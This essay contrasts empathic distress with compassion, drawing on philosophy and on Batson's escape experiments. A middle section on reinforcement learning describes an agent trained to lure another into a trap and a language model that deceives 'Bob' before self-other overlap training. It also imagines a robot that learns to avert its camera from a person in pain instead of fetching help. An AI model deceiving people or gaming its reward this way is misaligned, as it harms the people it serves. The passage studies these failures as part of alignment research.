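# Empathic distress and avoidance: how motivation based on sharing others' suffering can fail to help them

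## How sharing another's suffering can motivate relief without help

Empathic distress, which psychologists also call personal distress, is an unpleasant, self-focused feeling in response to another's suffering. A person in empathic distress wants that feeling to end. Psychologists distinguish it from compassion, in which a person wants the sufferer to fare better. Either feeling can lead someone to help, but a person in empathic distress has other ways to stop feeling bad, and many of them are easier than helping.

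Suppose a man has fallen off his bicycle and sits on the kerb holding his leg. A woman on her way to work sees him, and his face and groans upset her. She can call an ambulance and wait with him. She can cross the road and turn the corner, or walk past him while thinking hard about her first meeting. Or she can crouch down and tell him it looks like nothing until he stops groaning and manages a smile, then leave.

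All of these responses end her discomfort, but only the ambulance helps his leg. Crossing the road and thinking about the meeting are escapes, which end her own distress without changing his situation. The reassurance is harder to judge. It changes the signal (what others can observe of his state) and may even change his felt state for a few minutes, but it may not improve his welfare, which includes whether he walks properly next month.

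Her choice depends largely on her ultimate goal, the thing she wants for its own sake. Turning the corner doesn't help if she wants the man to recover, but if she wants her own discomfort to stop, it works as well as calling the ambulance and takes less time. An onlooker who sees her make the call can't tell which goal she has, because either one would lead her to call if there were no corner to turn.

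### Mandeville, Kant and Darwin

The observation that people who share another's suffering may act to relieve their own is at least three centuries old. In *The Fable of the Bees*, the Anglo-Dutch physician and philosopher Bernard Mandeville finds no merit in saving a baby about to drop into a fire. He argues that the rescuer acts for his own benefit, because watching the baby fall "would have caused a Pain, which Self-preservation compell'd us to prevent".

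In the case of the baby, people relieve their own distress by rescuing the child, because there is no time to do anything else. Mandeville's essay on charity schools, which he added to a later edition, describes a case in which people can find relief without helping. People who meet a beggar with open sores look away, walk faster, and would stop their ears if they were not ashamed to. If the beggar keeps after them, they pay, "from the same Motive as they pay their Corn-cutter, to walk easy". Mandeville adds that pity is aroused by sight or sound and fades with distance, and that people who see such sights daily hardly feel it. The beggar displays the worst of his ailments, real or invented, because doing so brings in money. This evidence is anecdotal, and Mandeville was inclined to find self-love under most virtues. His account of the beggar could be right even if not all pity works this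 way. Mandeville himself called pity the most amiable of our weaknesses and thought society could hardly subsist without it.

Immanuel Kant treated escaping from others' suffering as a moral failing. In the *Doctrine of Virtue*, the second part of his *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he writes that we have a duty to seek out the places where the poorest live, and "not to shun sickrooms or debtors' prisons" for fear of painful feelings we may be unable to resist. He has in mind people who share others' suffering, since someone who felt nothing would have no reason to stay away.

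Kant compares the passive sharing of feelings to the spread of a disease. Moran (2020), in *Kant on Sympathy with the Fate of Others*, traces Kant's word for it, *Mitleidenschaft*, to a physician's report from a barracks on Long Island, where in 1783 several soldiers briefly fell into the mania of a comrade they were watching. Such contagion makes more people suffer without curing anyone. Kant instead requires active participation in the other's fate. Fahmy (2009), in *Active Sympathetic Participation*, argues that commentators have underrated this duty by reducing it to a duty to cultivate sympathetic feelings. On her reading, the feelings are a means to that participation. A person cultivates them by staying where others suffer, by working on the envy or indifference that blocks sympathy, and by judging which of the resulting feelings deserve endorsement. Without that judgment, others can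 manipulate the sympathizer. Kant describes the sentimental man as someone other people play like an organ, a description that would fit the man who pays Mandeville's beggar.

Writers often use a remark by Charles Darwin to summarize the idea that sharing another's suffering motivates us to relieve our own distress, though Darwin had doubts about this account, which he attributed to Adam Smith and Alexander Bain. In the fourth chapter of *The Descent of Man* (1871), he explains that the sight of another person's hunger or cold revives our memory of such states, and we relieve the other "in order that our own painful feelings may be at the same time relieved". He then objects that this cannot explain why a loved one's suffering moves us immeasurably more than a stranger's, since the sight of either should revive the same memories.

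In the same chapter, Darwin describes swallows that tend their nestlings for weeks but desert them in autumn, when the urge to migrate is strong. In his account, the mother leaves when her young are out of sight. He supposes that if she had a human mind, she would suffer agonies of remorse at the end of the journey, because she could not stop picturing the dying nestlings. Leaving is therefore a less complete escape for a creature that remembers and reflects, and the woman who turned the corner may still remember the cyclist's face at lunch.

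Biologists now look for the same motive in animals. In *Why help others?*, Chen, Han and Yin (2023) review work on rodents, non-human primates and small children, and name three motives for helping: concern for the other, relief of one's own distress, and a desire for company. In one experiment, a free rat could open the door of a narrow tube that held another rat. Free rats that could also withdraw into a dark chamber took longer to open the door. This fits a motive of self-relief, although rats like dark places anyway. In another experiment, the rat that needed rescuing sat in water, and the helper could release it only into a separate dry compartment where the two could not meet. The helpers continued to release it. This counts against company as the whole motive, but it does not separate concern for the wet rat from a wish to relieve the helper's own distress.

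### Reinforcement learning, reward and learned value

Relief and help could also diverge in a machine, depending on how its designers train it. Reinforcement learning trains a program, usually called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, its surroundings change, and the training procedure adjusts the agent based on the result, so that over many rounds it develops habits nobody programmed.

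The reward is the number used to adjust the agent's behaviour. Behaviour that precedes a high reward becomes more likely, and behaviour that precedes a low one becomes less likely. Designers choose the rule that produces the number and hope it strengthens the behaviour they want. The method does not require the agent to enjoy anything, even though "reward" usually means something pleasant.

A small experiment by Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, illustrates how much an agent's behavior can depend on what it is rewarded for. Two simulated agents move about a plane with two landmarks, a goal and a trap. Only the blue agent can tell which is which, so the red agent follows it. When the blue agent was rewarded for being close to the goal itself, it learned to go straight there, and the red agent followed. When the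 blue agent was instead rewarded for the red agent being in the trap, it learned to head for the trap first, lure the red agent in, and then go to the goal.

Rewards often come late, so many agents also learn values. A learned value is an estimate of how much reward will follow from a given situation. In the usual notation the value of a situation *s* is

V(s) = the expected sum of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

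where r₁, r₂ and so on are the coming rewards and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. After each step the training procedure compares the old estimate with the reward that arrived plus the discounted estimate for the new situation, and shifts the old estimate towards that sum. Value thus spreads backwards in time. A corridor that leads to a charging point acquires a high value, though no reward ever arrives in the corridor itself.

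### Why some researchers want empathy in machines

Most work on AI safety tries to make systems follow the intentions of the people who use or build them. *Not Just for Therapy Chatbots*, a student project from a course on AI alignment, suggests that conformity to human intentions may not be enough, and that research on human moral psychology might help to fill the gap. Carauleanu, who works at the company AE Studio, worries more specifically about deception. A system that has learned to mislead people can pass its tests and still pursue something its designers would reject.

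The appeal to empathy rests on brain research. Carauleanu and colleagues cite studies in which people who had performed extreme acts of altruism showed unusually similar activity in the anterior insula, a region involved in empathy, when they were in distress and when they witnessed another's distress. People with psychopathic traits showed less of this overlap in response to pain, and other studies found them more willing to deceive and manipulate. These findings are correlations in humans, so they leave open whether increasing the overlap would make people or anything else kinder.

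Self-other overlap is the degree to which a brain or network represents others in the same way as it represents itself, and self-other overlap training tries to increase it. Carauleanu and colleagues gave a small language model, Mistral 7B Instruct, pairs of prompts that differed only in whom they concerned. One prompt gave the model the goal of stealing an item and ended at the point of suggesting a room to itself. The other described a burglar called Bob and ended at the point of suggesting a room to Bob. The training then reduced the difference between the model's outputs on the two prompts. The team hopes that, because a deceiver has to separate what it would tell itself from what it tells its victim, a network that handles both alike will have less room to deceive. They also hope, in future work, to make the way a model represents its own preferences more like the way it represents its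 user's.

The main test told the model which room held a valuable object, gave it the goal of having the object for itself, and required it to name a room to Bob. The model sent Bob to the wrong room 95.2% of the time before training and 15.9% on average afterwards, while its score on a general measure of ability changed little. Changing Bob's name or the wording of the request made little difference, but the training had less effect in other stories. The rate of deception fell only from 98.4% to 57.8% in a treasure hunt and from 100% to 94.6% in an escape room. Some of the honest answers came with odd reasons. In one, the model pointed Bob to the right room and explained that the plastic fork in the other room was a decoy to mislead others. A model could produce that result by learning to answer for Bob as it would for itself, without any regard for Bob.

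The version with two simulated agents raises the same doubt more sharply. The team started from the deceptive blue agent, kept its deceptive reward, and added a penalty on the difference between its network's activity when the red agent was out of view and when the red agent was artificially placed in view. A second penalty kept the agent's movements close to what they had been, to preserve distinctions that the task needs. The trained agent behaved much like the honest one. But a network can also shrink the first penalty by responding less to whether the red agent is there. In this game that would be enough for honest behaviour, because an agent that ignores its follower has no reason to visit the trap. It would still be a poor kind of empathy, because ignoring the follower would not help if the follower needed rescuing.

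Neither experiment involves suffering or rewards the agent for how another is doing. But suppose overlap worked as its supporters hope, so that signs of someone's pain counted for the agent much as damage to itself would. The agent would then have something close to a coupled reward, which falls when it registers another's state as bad and rises when it registers that state as good. Consider a hypothetical household robot whose only reward signal is the loss of one point for every minute in which it registers a person as in pain. Fetching help takes ten minutes with the person in view, so the robot loses ten points, while turning its camera to the wall takes one minute and loses it one point. Training would therefore teach the robot to value turning its camera away more highly than fetching help.

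Different figures would give a different answer. The robot might keep losing points for a pain it remembers, as Darwin's swallow would if it had a human mind, or the wall might deprive it of something else it values. Learning might also gradually remove the overlap itself, though Carauleanu and the researcher Steven Byrnes have disagreed about this. People face similar incentives, yet many still stop for the cyclist. If an agent acts on the distress it registers in itself, what makes it help the sufferer instead of just ceasing to register the distress?

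## How empathic distress differs from compassion

Whether people help someone they see suffering depends partly on whether they feel empathic distress or compassion. In *Antecedents, Correlates, and Sequelae of Children's Empathy-related and Prosocial Responding*, the developmental psychologist Nancy Eisenberg (2017) describes how empathy, or feeling roughly what another person feels, can lead to either personal distress or sympathy (sorrow or concern for that person). A woman who sees a fallen cyclist may first feel something like his pain, and then become either anxious to get away or sorry for him.

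A person in empathic distress ultimately wants relief for themselves, while a compassionate person ultimately wants the sufferer to be better off. Empathic distress also feels bad by definition, whereas compassion isn't defined by any particular feeling, so a compassionate person can be sad, frightened or calm.

### Catching, imagining and reading feelings

Emotional contagion is simpler than either empathic distress or compassion. *Empathy and compassion* (Singer and Klimecki, 2014) uses the term for cases in which people pick up a feeling without distinguishing themselves from the other person, as babies already do. The soldiers on Long Island who came to share their comrade's mania may have caught it this way. A person in empathic distress, however, usually knows that someone else is the one hurt, which is why it occurs to her to relieve her distress by crossing the road.

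Perspective taking means imagining another person's point of view. In *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans*, the social psychologist Daniel Batson (2009) distinguishes two ways of doing it. Imagining how the other person feels tends to produce empathic concern, Batson's term for compassion. Imagining how one would feel in the other's place can help one understand an unfamiliar situation, but people may focus so much on their own reactions that they lose sight of the other person. Perspective taking doesn't supply a motive by itself; a chess player, for example, imagines the opponent's view of the board in order to win. Preckel and Kanske (2018) say that perspective taking produces abstract knowledge about another's mind, not an emotion.

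A swindler may be very good at judging what others think and feel without having compassion for them. Some evidence suggests that this skill and compassion are distinct in ordinary people too. In two samples, of 285 and 192 people, *The Relationship between Empathy and Charitable Giving* (Anderson, Wondrash and Martingano, 2025) found that empathic concern predicted intentions to give to charity (though not to political or religious charities), while perspective taking and the ability to recognize emotions did not. *Boosting Empathy and Compassion Through Mindfulness-Based and Socioemotional Dyadic Practice* reports a randomized trial of app-based training in which compassion for others rose slightly, by about a quarter to a third of a standard deviation, but participants became no better at inferring what others think.

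Compassion doesn't require a shared feeling. Batson gives the example of concern for an unconscious accident victim, who feels nothing that anyone could share. He also doubts that people feel compassion because they see themselves in the sufferer. In one of his experiments, undergraduate women read about Kayla, who was recovering from a badly broken leg. In different versions of the story, Kayla was a 20-year-old student, a small child, an adult dog or a puppy. The women rated the student as most like themselves but reported the least concern for her: 4.25 on a seven-point scale, against 5.42 for the child, 5.22 for the dog and 4.84 for the puppy. They may have thought that a student needs less help. Even so, the result casts some doubt on the hope behind self-other overlap training that care for others follows from representing them as one represents oneself.

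### Rival vocabularies

Much of the confusion in this field comes from researchers using the same words for different things. The developmental psychologist Martin Hoffman used "empathic distress" broadly, for any distress at another's suffering, and thought that it normally leads people to help. In his account, it becomes self-focused only when it is too strong to bear, a state he called empathic over-arousal. The neuroscientists Olga Klimecki and Tania Singer (2017), in *The Compassionate Brain*, use "empathic distress" only for the self-focused state, in which people share another's suffering almost as if it were happening to them and want to withdraw. Readers could mistake this difference in terminology for a disagreement about the facts.

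| Researcher | Wanting one's own relief | Concern for the sufferer | Use of "empathy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batson | Personal distress | Empathic concern | Often short for empathic concern |
| Eisenberg | Personal distress | Sympathy | Feeling much as the other feels, which can lead to either response |
| Hoffman | Personal distress, after over-arousal | Sympathetic distress | A feeling that fits the other's situation better than one's own |
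| Klimecki and Singer | Empathic distress | Compassion | Sharing another's emotion while knowing whose it is |

Eisenberg builds on Hoffman's idea of over-arousal. She expects people who can keep their reaction to another's pain moderate to feel sympathy, and people who can't to focus on their own discomfort. Her studies of schoolchildren fit this. Among children with at least moderate self-control, those with more intense emotions were also more sympathetic. In general, however, these responses are only weakly linked to emotion regulation. *A Meta-Analysis of the Relationship Between Emotion Regulation and Social Affect*, which pools 58 samples, reports that healthy ways of regulating emotion correlate at 0.19 with compassion and −0.12 with empathic distress.

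### How a state feels and what it aims at

Researchers often distinguish empathic distress from compassion by how the state feels and what the person wants, and treat these two tests as one. A diagram in Klimecki and Singer's *Compassion* (2015) links compassion with love, good health and a motive to help, and empathic distress with stress, burnout and withdrawal. These features may often go together, but a person can have some from each group.

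The usual questionnaire measures what people feel but not whom they feel it for. *Distress and empathy* (Batson, Fultz and Schoenrade, 1987) lists words such as "alarmed", "upset" and "worried" for personal distress, and "sympathetic", "tender" and "warm" for empathic concern. But people can also be alarmed on someone else's behalf. When a colleague described a child who shares Bambi's fear during the film, Batson asked whether the child becomes afraid while the predator is stalking Bambi, before Bambi notices. If so, the child can't have caught the fear from Bambi and must be afraid for Bambi, yet would still score high on personal distress.

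How people act when their options change is better evidence of what they want. Batson describes research by Mark Sibicky and colleagues in which participants could help a person in the short term. For half of the participants, helping also risked harming that person in the long term. In that half, participants whom the experimenters had led to feel empathic concern helped less. This suggests that they cared about the person's welfare, including in the long term. If they had only wanted the visible need to go away, they would have had little reason to hold back.

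### Training people to share suffering or to feel compassion

The best-known evidence that empathic distress and compassion differ comes from two training studies by Klimecki, Singer and colleagues. In both studies, participants watched short documentary clips in a brain scanner. Some clips showed people suffering, such as a woman crying after an earthquake, and others showed people walking or talking. Participants rated how much empathy, positive emotion and negative emotion they felt in response to each clip.

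In the first study, people new to meditation learned a traditional exercise called loving-kindness. They pictured a benefactor, themselves, a friend, a stranger, a difficult person and finally all beings, and silently wished each of them happiness and health. The training took about a week, with an introductory evening, one full day, several one-hour evening sessions and practice at home. A control group spent the same time learning to memorize items by attaching them to places along an imagined route through Zurich. After compassion training, people reported more positive feeling in response to both kinds of clip, but their negative feeling didn't change. The control group showed no such increase in positive feeling.

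In the second study, participants spent about a week practising taking on others' pain as if it were their own, with sentences such as "I share your pain", and then another week practising compassion. Sharing pain increased their negative feelings, even in response to the clips of everyday life. After the compassion training, their negative feelings had returned to their original level and their positive feelings had increased. A control group did two rounds of memory training instead.

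*Differential pattern of functional brain plasticity after compassion and empathy training* (Klimecki et al., 2014) describes the brain networks affected by the two kinds of training as non-overlapping. Training in sharing others' pain increased activity in the anterior insula and the anterior midcingulate cortex, which also respond when people are in pain themselves. Compassion training increased activity in the medial orbitofrontal cortex, the ventral striatum and part of the anterior cingulate cortex, areas that earlier studies had linked to positive feeling and affiliation.

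These results come from small groups. *A Systematic Review of Associations between Amount of Meditation Practice and Outcomes* lists 25 trained participants and 28 controls in the second study, all healthy female volunteers who were not randomly assigned to groups. The amount they practised was unrelated to how much they changed. The feelings were self-reported, and people who have spent a week trying to feel others' pain know what answer a researcher is hoping for. Everyone who learned compassion had also first learned to share pain, so their negative feeling might have subsided anyway once they stopped the first exercise. A group that went from sharing pain to memory training would have shown whether it did.

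Self-reports can be especially unreliable for empathic distress. Eisenberg found that boys whose parents discouraged them from showing harmless negative emotions had faster heartbeats and sweatier skin during a sad film, both markers of distress, but reported little distress. To address the effect of participants' expectations, Ashar, Andrews-Hanna and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of compassion training on brain responses to suffering others*, randomly assigned 57 people to four weeks of compassion meditation, to a placebo that they believed to be a compassion-enhancing hormone, or to a condition that only made them more familiar with the sufferers.

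The scans also can't show what people wanted. Klimecki and Singer note that the networks for care and for reward largely overlap, so extra activity there could mean that after the training people cared more about the woman in the earthquake, or that they found watching her less unpleasant. In the second case the training would itself be a kind of escape, since it would make the viewer feel better without helping the woman.

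Behavioural evidence makes this less likely to be the whole story. In a study that Klimecki and Singer also describe, pairs of players moved through a computer maze towards treasure worth real money, and one could spend a scarce key to open a gate for the other. People helped more after several days of compassion training, and those who had practised most gave the most help to players who couldn't return it. Memory training had no such effect. But no group trained in sharing pain, so the study doesn't show whether that would have made people less helpful. In another study, people who had trained in compassion more often gave up their seat to a person on crutches, but so did people who had trained in mindfulness.

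### "Empathic distress fatigue"

People who care for the sick or traumatized sometimes become exhausted and withdraw from those they look after, a condition widely known as compassion fatigue. In *Empathic Distress Fatigue Rather Than Compassion Fatigue* (2011), Klimecki and Singer argue that carers wear out because they keep taking on others' pain, not because they feel compassion, and that the condition should therefore be called empathic distress fatigue. On this view, the remedy is more compassion and less sharing of pain, whereas the old name could lead a nurse to conclude that she should care less.

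The later training studies fit the proposal to rename compassion fatigue "empathic distress fatigue", especially the finding that a week of practice in sharing others' pain made people react more negatively even to ordinary scenes. But the participants were healthy volunteers who watched clips for a few weeks, so the studies don't show what exhausts a nurse after ten years. The new name also depends on compassion being pleasant. If compassion is defined by what a person wants, a nurse who wants her patients to recover is compassionate even when many of them die. Having that wish repeatedly frustrated could exhaust her even if she never confused their pain with her own. It seems safer to treat the renaming as a hypothesis about the cause of burnout than as a correction of terms.

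### Evidence against a clean split

Ashar and colleagues (2017), in *Empathic Care and Distress*, found separate brain patterns for the two responses but did not find that distress kept people from giving. Sixty-six adults listened to 24 true stories of hardship in a scanner. They then heard the stories again outside the scanner and rated, moment by moment, their distress and their "empathic care" (a warm wish to be close to the person). The team used the scans to build a brain marker for each feeling. Each marker's predictions correlated at about 0.6 with the ratings of people whose data had not been used to build it.

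The care marker relied more on the nucleus accumbens and the medial orbitofrontal cortex, which agrees well with the compassion training studies. The distress marker relied more on areas that handle movement and touch. When another 200 people rated the same stories for more basic feelings, care was associated with both happiness and sadness, while distress was associated only with negative feelings. Compassion seems to mix warmth with sorrow, so a pleasant feeling is a poor sign of it.

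Participants could also donate part of their payment after each story, and both markers predicted how much they gave. Neuroscience News' *Brain Imaging Reveals Neural Roots of Caring* presents this as a surprise for those who think of distress as a deterrent. The result shows that distress doesn't always stop people from giving. But people can also donate to feel better, so the donations can't show whether the distressed listeners wanted relief for themselves or help for the people in the stories.

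A German experiment suggests that whether people feel concern or distress depends mainly on the situation. Fabi, Weber and Leuthold (2019), in *Empathic concern and personal distress depend on situational but not dispositional factors*, showed 58 students pictures of people who had just lost their mother, had violent chest pain, or were fine. The students felt more concern than distress in response to grief, by 1.44 points on an eight-point scale, but more distress than concern in response to chest pain, by 0.65 points. The students' mood beforehand also mattered, but their scores on a questionnaire about their general tendency to feel concern or distress made no significant difference.

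Fifty-eight students may be too few to detect a modest effect of personality. Fabi and colleagues cite earlier studies that found correlations of 0.24 to 0.35 between personality and people's reactions on a given occasion. A more striking result is that students who reported more concern generally also reported more distress, with a correlation of 0.78. One would expect this if some students were more moved by the pictures than others, or tended to give higher ratings.

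The team also looked for an urge to approach or withdraw. The students pushed or pulled a lever when they heard a tone, which made the picture shrink or grow. The researchers expected distress to speed up movements away from the picture, but stronger feelings of either kind went with faster movements in both directions. Moving a lever in response to a tone is very different from leaving a person in pain, so this is only weak evidence against the idea that distress makes people withdraw. The wording of the questionnaire matters more, because the three items for distress were German words for "worried", "alarmed" and "anxious", and someone who sees a colleague clutching his chest has good reason to feel all three on the colleague's behalf.

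### Whether distressed people help less

A 1982 review that pooled existing research found no relation between empathy and helping. Eisenberg argues that the review mixed up sympathy and distress. In her team's studies, children watched films about others in need and then had a chance to help the children in the film or others like them. Children whose heartbeat slowed, or who looked concerned, tended to help more. Signs of distress predicted less helping or no difference in helping.

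One exception is helping on request. Eisenberg's team watched preschoolers and distinguished those who shared spontaneously from those who shared when another child asked. Children who gave in to requests tended to be unassertive and prone to personal distress. They resemble Mandeville's pedestrians, who pay the beggar once he won't leave them alone. Children who shared spontaneously more often mentioned others' needs when reasoning about moral dilemmas. The team followed the children into their early thirties, and the spontaneous sharers were more likely to make costly donations as adolescents and to describe themselves as sympathetic as adults.

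Among adults, the results also depend on what researchers measure. In *Empathic concern drives costly altruism*, FeldmanHall, Dalgleish and colleagues (2015) found that a general tendency to feel concern predicted costly help, while a general tendency to feel distress did not. However, *Extraordinary Altruists Exhibit Enhanced Self–Other Overlap in Neural Responses to Distress* found unusually high self-other overlap in response to pain among 25 people who had given a kidney to a stranger. Sharing pain evidently didn't stop these donors from helping. They may share pain readily and still want, above all, for the stranger to live.

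*The relationship between sadness and prosocial behavior* (Fan and Cheng, 2026), a meta-analysis of 41 studies and 10,173 people, found that sadder people were slightly more helpful, with a correlation of 0.13. Sadness isn't the same as personal distress, since people can be sad for someone else or about something unrelated, but the result makes it hard to argue that feeling bad in itself turns people away from others.

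In these studies, distress seems to predict less help or no difference when helping requires a sacrifice or nobody asks for it, and sometimes more help when giving is easy, so they don't support a general rule that distress reduces helping. In a reply to Batson's essay, the psychologist Eric Stocks suggests that an unpleasant feeling caught from another person leads to helping only when there is no easier way to get rid of it, which fits this pattern.

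### A frantic mother and a calm observer

A person's aim distinguishes compassion from empathic distress better than their feelings do. Suppose a mother finds that her small son has swallowed a battery. She is shaking, she shouts at the ambulance dispatcher, and she would tick every item on a checklist of distress words. Judged by her feelings, she is in empathic distress. But suppose someone offered her a pill that would calm her at once and leave the boy untreated. Most parents would be appalled, because they want the child to be safe. By this test of aim, she feels compassion, however little it resembles the state that loving-kindness training produces.

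She may also want her own panic to stop. Batson accepts that a person can have selfish and altruistic motives at the same time, so we don't need to decide which one she "really" has. Her panic could make her worse at helping if she is too upset to follow the dispatcher's instructions. But she would still be trying to save him, so this would be a failure of skill under pressure rather than an escape.

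Suppose a man watches a report about a flood. He feels tenderness towards the families on the roofs, silently wishes them well, and does nothing. Eisenberg would say that he may feel sympathy, which doesn't always bring a desire to help. For her, whether it amounts to compassion depends on such things as what he would have to give up to help, whether he can help at all, and what else needs his attention. If he has no money and lives on another continent, we can infer little from his inaction. If he could pay for a boat with money he wouldn't miss and still does nothing, it is hard to believe that he wants the families to fare better, and he may simply enjoy feeling kind.

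An easy and effective way to help would settle his case. An easy way to escape would settle the mother's, but few researchers could decently offer a parent one. Batson's laboratory offered an easy escape to students who were watching a stranger receive what looked like electric shocks.

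## Experiments that let people leave instead of helping

Being able to leave easily should make people help less often if they want only to end their own distress, but not if they want the sufferer to fare better. Batson and his colleagues tested this in a series of experiments. They let some participants leave but not others, and compared how many in each group helped.

Batson and Shaw (1991), in *Evidence for Altruism*, illustrate the reasoning with two colleagues, Suzie and Frank. One morning Suzie is unusually attentive to Frank, who has money. Her behaviour could mean that she likes him or that she wants him to take her to a concert. After lunch she finds that her father has sent her two tickets, and she walks past Frank to invite John. Frank can now tell that she wanted to go to the concert, because she lost interest in him once she could go without him.

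### Which goals helping can serve

Letting people leave tests for only one selfish goal, and they may have others. Batson and Shaw's three-path model sorts motives for helping by how they arise. On one path, people expect rewards for helping or punishments for not helping, including private ones such as pride and guilt. On another, people see someone in need and feel aversive arousal, an unpleasant agitation that includes empathic distress, which they want to stop. On the third, they imagine how the other person is affected, feel compassion, and want the need itself to end. Someone who sees an accident can have all of these motives.

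Whatever the goal, the onlooker weighs costs against benefits and looks for the cheapest way to reach it. The model allows these ways:

| What the onlooker wants | Helping | Someone else helping | A good excuse | Leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise or pride | Works | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| No blame or guilt | Works | Works | Works | Fails |
| An end to their own distress | Works | Works | Fails | Works |
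| The other person to fare better | Works | Works | Fails | Fails |

Helping serves every goal in the table, but leaving serves only the wish to end one's own distress. Someone who helps to win praise may get it just for trying, but someone who helps to relieve their own distress or to make the sufferer better off needs the help to succeed.

In this model, compassionate people also weigh the burden of helping against how much they value the other person's recovery, and they will not help if the burden is greater. Someone who leaves may therefore still have felt compassion. Batson and Shaw add that the feeling can then fade, or that people can get rid of it by denying the need or thinking less of the person who has it. They may then stop wanting the person to recover, even though the person's need has not been met.

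### Elaine and the electric shocks

Batson and four colleagues reported two experiments with this design in *Is Empathic Emotion a Source of Altruistic Motivation?* (1981). In the first, 44 women each watched a young woman named Elaine on a screen as she appeared to receive uncomfortable electric shocks, though no one was actually being shocked. Elaine seemed unusually sensitive to the shocks, and the experimenter asked each participant whether she would take the remaining ones in Elaine's place.

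The experimenters told some of the women that they would have to keep watching if they refused to help, and told the others that they could leave if they refused. They also described Elaine's values and interests as either very similar to the participant's or very different, because they expected people to feel more compassion for someone similar. Each of the four groups had eleven women.

| | Could leave | Had to keep watching |
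|---|---|---|
| Elaine seemed different | 2 of 11 helped (18%) | 7 of 11 helped (64%) |
| Elaine seemed similar | 10 of 11 helped (91%) | 9 of 11 helped (82%) |

When Elaine seemed different, most of the women took her place only if they would otherwise have had to watch. When she seemed similar, nearly all of those who could have left took her place anyway. If all the women had wanted only relief, being able to leave should have reduced helping in both cases.

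Similarity is an indirect way to produce compassion, though, and Batson's later experiment with Kayla, in which students felt less concern for a fellow student than for a puppy, makes it look less reliable than it did in 1981. The other Elaine experiment instead changed how the women interpreted their feelings. The experimenters gave them a placebo, telling some that it would make them feel warm and sensitive and others that it would make them uneasy. Watching Elaine tends to produce both feelings, so women who attributed their unease to the capsule would conclude that they mainly felt compassion for her, while those who attributed their warmth to it would conclude that they were mainly distressed. Only the women who thought they were mainly distressed helped less when they could leave.

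Miyazono and Inarimori (2021), in *Empathy, Altruism, and Group Identification*, describe an earlier capsule experiment by Batson's group in which participants heard a fictional news report about Katie Banks, who was struggling after her parents' death. Among participants who had imagined Katie's feelings, those who believed the capsule was making them agitated offered less help than those who believed it was relaxing them, probably because they attributed their compassion to the capsule.

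Miho Toi and Batson (1982) replaced the shocks with a more ordinary need. Students heard about Carol, a classmate who had broken both legs in a car accident and wanted help going through the lecture notes she had missed. Some expected to see her in class the following week, so refusing would not spare them the sight of her. Others expected her to study at home. The experimenters asked half the students to imagine how Carol felt and the other half to stay objective. In experiments published in 1983, Batson's group instead asked participants how distressed and how compassionate they felt. Batson and Shaw count more than half a dozen experiments of this kind by 1991, and say that being able to leave easily reduced helping only among people who felt mainly distress.

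### Whether leaving ends the distress

Letting people leave is a fair test only if they expect leaving to bring relief. A woman who leaves the laboratory may keep thinking about Elaine, as Darwin imagined a swallow would keep thinking about the nestlings she had abandoned. If the compassionate women expected this, they might have taken the shocks to avoid being troubled by the memory.

Stocks, Lishner and Decker (2009), in *Altruism or psychological escape*, tested this by telling some participants that a training session would erase their memory of what they had just heard about a person in need, and telling others that it would strengthen that memory. People who had imagined the person's feelings still helped when they expected to forget. This is a clever answer to the objection, but it relies on participants believing that the session could erase a memory. Both experiments were also small,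 each comparing 24 people who imagined the person's feelings with 24 who tried to stay detached.

### Guilt, pride and sadness

Leaving doesn't remove guilt, so the compassionate women might have stayed to avoid feeling guilty. In 1988 Batson's group tested this by giving some participants an excuse not to help. In one experiment, participants could pledge time to help a young woman, on a form that showed how seven other students had answered. The form showed either that five had agreed, which would make refusing look mean, or that only two had, which would make it look normal. Participants who felt little compassion helped less when most others had refused, while those who felt a lot helped about as often either way.

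In another experiment, participants could volunteer to take a fellow student's shocks, but had to pass a test to qualify. Some heard that most students passed and others that most failed. Someone who believed the test was hard and mainly wanted to avoid guilt could volunteer, try half-heartedly and use the difficulty as an excuse for failing. Participants who felt little compassion did worse when the test was supposedly hard. Those who felt a lot of compassion did better when it was supposedly hard, as one would expect if they wanted to qualify and thought they would have to work for it.

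The researchers also tested whether people helped in order to feel proud. They led participants to expect that they could save someone from shocks without giving anything up, and then, for some participants, cancelled the shocks by chance. Anyone who wanted credit for the rescue should have been disappointed. Among participants who felt compassion, mood improved about as much when the shocks were cancelled by chance as when they prevented the shocks themselves.

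Sadness is harder to rule out as a motive for helping. The social psychologist Robert Cialdini and his colleagues proposed that people who feel for a sufferer become sad, and help because helping cheers them up. A woman who is sad about Elaine may be just as sad after leaving, so the escape experiments might not detect this motive. This motive would also fit Fan and Cheng's finding that sadder people are slightly more helpful.

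To test this negative-state relief explanation, researchers promised some participants a pleasant experience whether or not they helped. People who only wanted to relieve their sadness could then refuse to help and wait for the experience. In 1988 Mark Schaller and Cialdini claimed that such an experiment supported the explanation, but admitted that the support was weak. The amount of help people offered favoured the explanation, but the result was statistically reliable only in an analysis devised afterwards. The share of people who helped fitted the compassion explanation at least as well. In two experiments by Batson's group the following year, compassionate participants helped even when they expected to be cheered up anyway. Batson and Shaw conclude that the negative-state relief explanation is probably wrong, but allow that they may be mistaken.

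### Helping someone who feels like part of oneself

In *Reinterpreting the Empathy-Altruism Relationship*, Cialdini, Brown and colleagues (1997) object that Batson's group ruled out these motives one at a time, in different situations. Guilt might drive helping in the experiment that tests for sadness, and sadness in the experiment that tests for guilt, so the experiments do not show that all of the motives are absent in any one situation.

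Cialdini and colleagues propose another explanation, "oneness", a sense that one's own identity and another person's partly merge. Batson holds that compassion arises when people feel close to someone or take that person's perspective. Cialdini's group cites evidence that the same conditions lead people to see more of themselves in the other person. If so, a woman who helps her sister may in a sense be helping herself. The group calls such help "nonaltruistic" rather than selfish, because they think the contrast between selfish and selfless loses its meaning when the two selves overlap.

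In three studies, with 90, 74 and 263 students, researchers asked each student to imagine a near stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a close relative in need. In one scenario the person had just lost their apartment, and the student chose among seven levels of help, from none to letting the person move in rent-free. The students also rated their compassion, distress and sadness. To measure oneness, the researchers asked them which pair of circles, from a set that overlapped to different degrees, best described the relationship, and how readily they would use the word "we" for it.

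In the first study, willingness to help correlated at 0.45 with compassion and at 0.76 with oneness. When the researchers controlled for the other measures, oneness explained 30% of the variation in helping and compassion explained less than 0.5%. In all three studies, compassion no longer significantly predicted helping once the analysis included oneness. The same was true among only the students who had imagined near strangers.

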